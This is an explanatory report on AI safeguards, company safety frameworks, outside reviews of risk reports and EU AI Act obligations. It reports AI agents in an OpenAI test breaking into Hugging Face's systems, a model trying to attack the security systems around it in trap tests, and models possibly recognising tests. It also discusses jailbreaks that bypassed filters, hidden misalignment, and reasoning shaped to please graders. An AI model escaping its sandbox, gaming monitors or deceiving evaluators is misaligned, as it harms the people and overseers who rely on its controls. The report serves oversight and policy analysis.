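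Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and a national "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation, though the campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

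In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operation targeted Latin America and was the first OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5 on its impact scale. Some of the evidence of success came from the operators' reports to a superior, which they had reason to exaggerate.

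Much of this misuse would have passed a content filter that checks one request at a time. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which such a filter has little reason to block, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Their fake research centre also employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. OpenAI's ban on users in Russia did not keep the operators out either, because they hid their location with VPNs, which route traffic through another country. Investigators have to connect accounts, behaviour and events outside the chatbot to recognise such an operation.

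These reports cover only the operations that a company detected and chose to publish, so they cannot show how common misuse is. An increase in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The reports do show that attackers change how they organise as well as their prompts, and a developer that only improves its jailbreak tests will miss this.

### Managing attacks and raising their cost

David C concludes that organisations can make prompt injection attacks less likely and less harmful but should not expect to eliminate them, and that they should not use a language model for a job where the remaining risk is too great. The UK institute keeps finding universal jailbreaks, which suggests that developers should not expect to eliminate those either.

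Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has spent a decade studying how AI systems withstand attack. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, describes him as having been fairly pessimistic about defences until recently. FAR.AI's results help explain why he changed his mind. The organisation attributes the two strongest models' resistance to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and every weakness it found in the other models was of a type that some developer already knew how to block.

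Both views can be right, because an attack can be impossible to rule out and still be too difficult for most people to attempt. It is less clear how far progress in blocking help with biological weapons will extend to other dangers. The UK institute suggests that a subject is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. Few people need detailed help with a biological weapon, so a filter can be strict. An agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers and act on some of them, and a filter that strict would make it useless. The evidence that layered safeguards make attacks harder is therefore strong for questions about weapons but weaker for agents.

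Making a model harder to break also matters less if attackers have an easier alternative. Someone who cannot break GPT-5.6 Sol can try Grok 4.5, or wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. The UK institute calls the delay before such a model appears an "adaptation buffer", because governments and companies can use it to prepare for a dangerous ability becoming widely available. The buffer may be short. In July 2026, the institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

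### Testing, permissions and repair

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A developer that knows its safeguards will weaken can reasonably be expected to prepare for that, although it would be unreasonable to demand a safeguard that never fails.

Besides running regression tests after each update, a developer should bring in adaptive testers when it adds a tool or learns of a new kind of attack. FAR.AI has published a voluntary minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company whose model fails it would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have prevented the failure. GovAI's report on biological misuse recommends that companies explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings appear.

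Developers and deployers should also limit what a compromised model can do. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should fall to the level that person would have. A stranger who publishes a web page has no right to email parents or open pupils' records, so the homework chatbot should lose both abilities while it reads the page. Ordinary software can enforce this limit even if the hidden instructions fully compromise the model. However, the agent becomes less useful because it has to stop for human approval more often.

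Fast repair matters because a method that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person only minutes to copy. David C advises companies to log what their models do with tools, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can give early warning. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with AI agents. In December, one of those agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued guidance on containing AI-driven intrusions more quickly (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

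Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Bug bounties help where they exist, but conventional software companies have had wider reporting systems for decades. In 2025, the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre began exploring how far the same approach could work for AI safeguards. Developers could start by publishing a contact address, promising not to punish researchers who report in good faith, and setting a deadline for their own replies.

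## How company frameworks link stronger models to stronger safeguards

Strong safeguards cost money and interrupt legitimate work, so developers do not apply the strictest ones to every model. Most leading developers use a written safety framework to decide which models need them. The framework lets a company set the rules before it has a finished model and a launch date to meet.

### The parts of a safety framework

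A framework begins with a short list of severe risks. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A risk counts as severe only if the potential harm is very large, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 would probably not have qualified.

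For each risk, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. In biology, the middle tier covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and the top tier covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The tiers are based on what a model is able to do, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still reach the top tier.

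Nobody can safely test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so developers test related skills. OpenAI starts with automated tests. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so human experts and outside testers then examine the model. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find tools or prompts that raise its performance. It has sometimes applied the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

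The last part links each threshold to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough. The rule is fixed in advance, but deciding whether a particular model satisfies it takes considerable judgement.

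*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds similar parts in other companies' frameworks. It also lists a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, a process for updating the policy, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

### Revisions at three companies

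Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised their rules, and the table lists the main changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion from the tracked risks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
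| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its rules on models that might resist human control | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind, and introduced regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Published a separate governance framework for Californian and EU rules | Tighter |
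| February to August 2026 | Anthropic | Changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons | Hard to compare |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required more monitoring during training and announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework | Tighter so far |

About a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its governance framework brought manipulation back as a risk because the EU's Code of Practice covers it. The new rules are thin, however. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

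The companies also use their frameworks differently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels. Anthropic still has thresholds, but in its risk reports it argues more broadly about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. A broader argument can include more evidence, but it is harder to tell when it has failed, whereas a threshold gives outsiders a fairly clear event to watch for.

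### Astra and the Critical threshold

Cybersecurity was the first field in which OpenAI placed a model at Critical, its highest threshold. The model was Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

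In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI first reported that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra because of strong results in early tests. Without waiting for a final answer, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved testing into isolated environments and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

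By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

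Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because Astra had to find the flaws itself, in software designed to resist attack.

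Criminal use of the model is one of two dangers that OpenAI's added safeguards address. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's own refusals, ten attempts have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses filters and monitors accounts. It applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky and looks for misuse spread across several conversations.

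The other danger is that the model itself takes actions nobody authorised. This became a practical concern in July, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to build traps, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but the traps resemble an incident OpenAI already knew about, and Astra may have recognised them as tests.

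OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops those that may be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the version of this monitoring that the company uses internally. Like Anthropic's newer filters, it first checks signals inside the model, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the model.

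OpenAI planned a more restricted release for Astra than for earlier models. The public version would lack the model's most advanced cyber abilities, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards would still affect ordinary users, since false alarms could stop even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop.

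Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paid for more monitoring and restricted the model's most valuable abilities. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, all within about four weeks of its first warning. It published the decision before the full test results, which it promised to publish at launch.

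### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic faced a similar problem a few months earlier. It considered the first Mythos model too dangerous for general use with any existing safeguards, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that this version, Fable 5, was Mythos 5 with added filters. Anthropic set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

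Someone soon found a jailbreak that bypassed the filters. The US government then imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. When the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic relaxed the biology filters in August and chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in September.

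The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this split. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing attack code, and most biology research. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

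Fewer blocks could mean that the filters have become more accurate or that they let more dangerous requests through. The number of blocks alone cannot show which, so Anthropic's statement needs evidence from tests with real attacks. Those tests matter more as the model improves, because each dangerous request that gets past Fable's filters reaches a more capable model. In a test with 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

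The same ability helps people who defend software. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. Pogorelec adds that business customers without approved access to Mythos 5.2 can still use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without unrestricted access.

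Anthropic also needs to detect misuse that its filters miss. *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some businesses cannot accept this, so Anthropic is developing a system that checks conversations stored on a customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

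Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore adopted similar arrangements. Each offers the public a powerful model with some abilities restricted and gives approved users access to more of those abilities. Both companies can adjust the restrictions as their filters improve, without training a new model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Restricting users does not deal with misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this danger. It assesses the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

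Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment running through all its behaviour. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. For a model with hidden misalignment throughout, however, it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". The argument therefore depends heavily on tests that would reveal such a model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

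METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

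METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than readers would assume.

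This kind of agreement becomes less reassuring each time the models improve. If a model is safe mostly because it could not carry out a catastrophic plan, a more capable successor needs different evidence of safety. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its rating from "very low" to "low", and that it discovered an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological weapons.

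Anthropic disclosed other failures in the report, and Mowshowitz discusses some of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic had graded the model's written reasoning during training. This is a problem because a model can learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. A company that hid such failures would look safer than Anthropic, so regulators and customers should be careful not to treat disclosure itself as a sign of worse practice.

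METR got much more access for a later review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up research and development dangerously. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

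Readers cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. That is better than leaving the evidence out without saying so, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

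### Who can change the rules

Critics of safety frameworks object that a company can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient, and competition makes this more likely. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals' releases allows it to reconsider its safeguards if another company lowers its own, and other companies could respond in the same way. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, since a pause by one company might only leave the lead to less careful ones.

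The people who apply the rules can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Companies can reply that rules fixed in 2023 would have become outdated. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Keeping the old rules would have preserved that gap in safeguards. Tests also become outdated. Because Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable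 model.

The reply is a good reason to revise a framework, but it does not justify every revision. A change is easier to trust when the company makes it before it knows how a particular model will score. OpenAI did reasonably well on this in August, when it applied its existing Critical threshold to Astra and accepted the delay, even though it was already planning a new framework. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports, which makes the two ratings harder to compare. It could solve this by publishing one set of results under both thresholds. Outside reviewers would also help more if they could comment on a change before it took effect.

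OpenAI has been slower to put its new rules in writing. In September, it promised a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November does not include a revised Preparedness Framework. For now, outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's current practice from the 2025 version and later posts.

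California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice, now let regulators hold companies to the frameworks they publish. OpenAI uses its governance framework for both laws and, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, formally assesses the framework at least once a year. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate policy, in which OpenAI can make commitments beyond the legal minimum and later withdraw them without changing the governance framework.

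## Continuing risk management under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes reassessing AI products after release a legal duty for companies that offer them in the EU. It regulates the most capable general-purpose models because they carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It also regulates high-risk systems, which are AI products used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or as safety parts in products such as medical devices. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to begin a year later, but the EU has postponed them.

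### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on the model. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its computers from intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties continue after release because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. However, the article sets no timetable for repeating the tests and requires incident reports only "without undue delay".

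The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, with procedures and deadlines, for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 still binds developers that do not sign, and they must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

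The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's statement that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers would gain a legal presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until the EU publishes one, developers can use the Code to help show that they comply. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, but a signatory that missed one would have to explain how it had still met its legal duty.

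### The framework and its trigger points

A signatory to the Code must write a safety framework, similar to those OpenAI and Anthropic first published voluntarily. For each main risk, the framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer doesn't run out of thresholds. For example, OpenAI's Astra reached the top cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so the framework OpenAI uses for the Code needs a tier above Astra's abilities.

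The developer also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with supporting reasons. The forecast gives the developer time to build safeguards before it needs them and gives the AI Office some warning.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a wider group of users or a new tool. For instance, a developer might run automated tests every month and again whenever it gives the model more computing power for each answer. If these tests, monitoring or an incident reveals a problem, the developer must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

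### From identifying a risk to accepting it

A full assessment begins with a list of risks. The developer must include four, among them cyberattacks and loss of control, and OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four. The developer must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health or privacy. For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen.

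For each risk, the developer then studies past incidents and research, tests the model, works out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a description such as "moderate". Testing must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed sets of questions.

Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the evidence with its risk tiers and adding a safety margin for error. The margin must allow for future gains in the model's abilities, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. A filter that blocked every attack in testing would therefore not be enough to justify a release if the developer had assumed that nobody would ever break it.

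If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the developer must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or withdraw a model already on the market. It then repeats the assessment from the beginning. The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk, so two developers could both follow the procedure and reach different decisions about similar models.

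### Monitoring after release

Signatories must monitor a model until they take it off the market. The European Commission's chapter suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's logs. If the developer also runs a product built on the model, it must monitor the model there too. This matters for a company such as OpenAI because much of what it can learn about its models comes from ChatGPT.

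The Code also requires a developer to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The second version lets evaluators measure what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards. The developer must also let them read the model's written reasoning, if it produces any. A developer is exempt from these duties if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment.

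Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. The Code partly addresses this by barring developers from retaliating against independent evaluators who test responsibly, and usually from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. But developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account may not have the same protection.

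### When developers must update their assessments

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this reasoning, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. Other reasons for an update include new tools, further training, a marked change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better tests that cast doubt on the old results. An incident with another company's similar model can also require an update.

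A developer that deliberately changes a model in one of these ways must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. After other events, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. Even without an obvious trigger, it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed.

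The framework has a longer review cycle. The developer must review it at least every 12 months, and sooner if the developer has reason to think that staff have not followed it or that it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become less effective. The review must record any failures to follow the framework, and each new version must list what changed and why. An outsider with access to these lists could see whether a developer had loosened its rules shortly before a release.

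### Deadlines for serious incidents

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
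| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the developer's response, while the analysis of the underlying cause can follow later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

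These categories cover much smaller events than company frameworks usually do. Under the Code, a developer may have to report serious harm to one person's mental health, so a repeat of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could be reportable if it seriously harmed a user.

Developers still have to decide what counts as a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting incidents, which gives developers some leeway. A company could also learn of fewer incidents by looking less carefully. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and deployers about any direct channels for reporting.

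### One model through a year

Suppose a company is training a model called Alder, its first with systemic risk, and plans to release it on 1 March 2027. On 4 January, it notifies the Commission that Alder will fall under the rules. The company must approve its framework within four weeks, by 1 February, and in any case at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

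The company finishes its full assessment and submits the Model Report by 1 March. If it needs more time, it can send a shorter report first and the rest within 15 business days, by 22 March, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

In May, the company wants Alder to browse the web and send emails, so it repeats the assessment, approves a new report on Friday 7 May and switches on the tools on Monday 10 May. The company has until 14 May to get the report to the AI Office, so the public can use the tools for several days before the regulator sees the argument that they are safe.

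On 12 July, the company learns that criminals used Alder to break into a hospital's network. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by 17 July. On 19 July, the company learns that a patient died after the attack delayed treatment, and it suspects that Alder contributed. The report on the death is due by 29 July.

The company is still working on the problem in August, so it sends an update on the breach by 14 August, four weeks after the first report. On 20 August, it gives the AI Office a revised Model Report explaining how the attackers got past its safeguards and what it has changed. It completes its corrective measures on 1 September and has until 31 October to send the final incident report.

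The next routine Model Report would be due by 20 February 2028, but the company can skip it because it plans to release a more capable model on 10 March. It still has to review the framework by 1 March, unless the July attack has already led to a review. Once the new model is released, Alder may no longer count among the company's most capable models. The six-month updates would then stop even if millions of people still used Alder, although another incident could require a new report.

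### High-risk systems

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its purpose, so a modest model can be part of a high-risk system. The European Commission lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education. If the tutoring firm from the earlier example adapted the homework chatbot to mark school entrance exams, the chatbot would probably become a high-risk system. In that case, the firm would be legally responsible as its provider because it had changed the chatbot's purpose.

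Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, describes this as a "continuous iterative process" that needs regular review and updating. The firm identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as lower marks for pupils who write in a second language. It estimates these risks for normal use and likely misuse, takes measures against them, and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then feeds later evidence from real exams back into the same process.

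Post-market monitoring provides evidence for continuing risk management. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. For example, schools using an AI marking system might report that marks changed after an update to the underlying model. The provider would then have to find out whether the system still met the legal requirements and correct it if not.

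The tutoring firm may be unable to do this alone, because it doesn't control the model. An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the company that first supplied the chatbot to give the firm technical documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A firm that wants to use the chatbot to mark exams should therefore check the supplier's terms before it starts.

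### What the AI Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Most of the high-risk rules had been due to begin six days later. The start date for high-risk rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

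The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable, in which the rules would start after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were available. The final law uses the latest start dates allowed under that proposal. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready, and they won't be postponed if the standards are late again.

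The Omnibus loosened the rules on monitoring plans only slightly. Providers of high-risk systems must still write a plan and include it in their technical documentation. But the Commission can no longer impose a binding template, and must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets a hospital supplier and a recruitment company monitor different things, but it will also make their plans harder for regulators to compare. The rules start for companies in the sensitive areas only three months after the deadline for the guidance.

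The Omnibus did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, but that duty depends on the definition of a high-risk system and on requirements that the Omnibus did postpone, so it will have little practical effect until those rules begin. The delay does not cover the duties for general-purpose models under Article 55. The Omnibus also added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

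### Arguments for and against the delay

The European Union justified the delay mainly by pointing out that technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that were supposed to supervise the rules and assess products. Companies would have had to guess what the law required and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. According to the regulation, the late standards and bodies had already made compliance more burdensome than expected and could have raised costs considerably. A small medical device company, for example, might have paid for an assessment before there were enough qualified assessors.

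However, the delay means that people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for the protection the EU promised them. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system in 2027 can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the fault may go unnoticed because nobody monitored the system closely enough. Companies that prepared for the original date have also spent money that slower competitors could save or spend later.

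Missing standards justify delaying some duties more than others. A company may need a standard to know how accurate a medical system must be, but it can record complaints, check results and repair known faults without one. The EU could have started basic monitoring in 2026 and postponed the more technical requirements. The Commission could then have based its guidance on what companies had learned.

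The Act's exemption for older systems also gives some companies a reason not to update their products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin generally has to comply only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and continue to sell the same design without meeting the new requirements. If it later redesigned the tool to make it safer, it might have to meet all of them.

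For generative AI, this incentive may be short-lived. Companies often replace the model inside a product, and a replacement that changes how the product works could count as a significant change. The effect will depend on how regulators interpret "significant". If even a safety repair counted, companies would have a reason to delay it.

### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

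Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, as the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The Commission can appoint outside experts for these evaluations and request access through a programming interface or to the source code, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*.

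MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. These details matter because access to an interface may not reveal how a company stores or monitors a model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling an open-weight model would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

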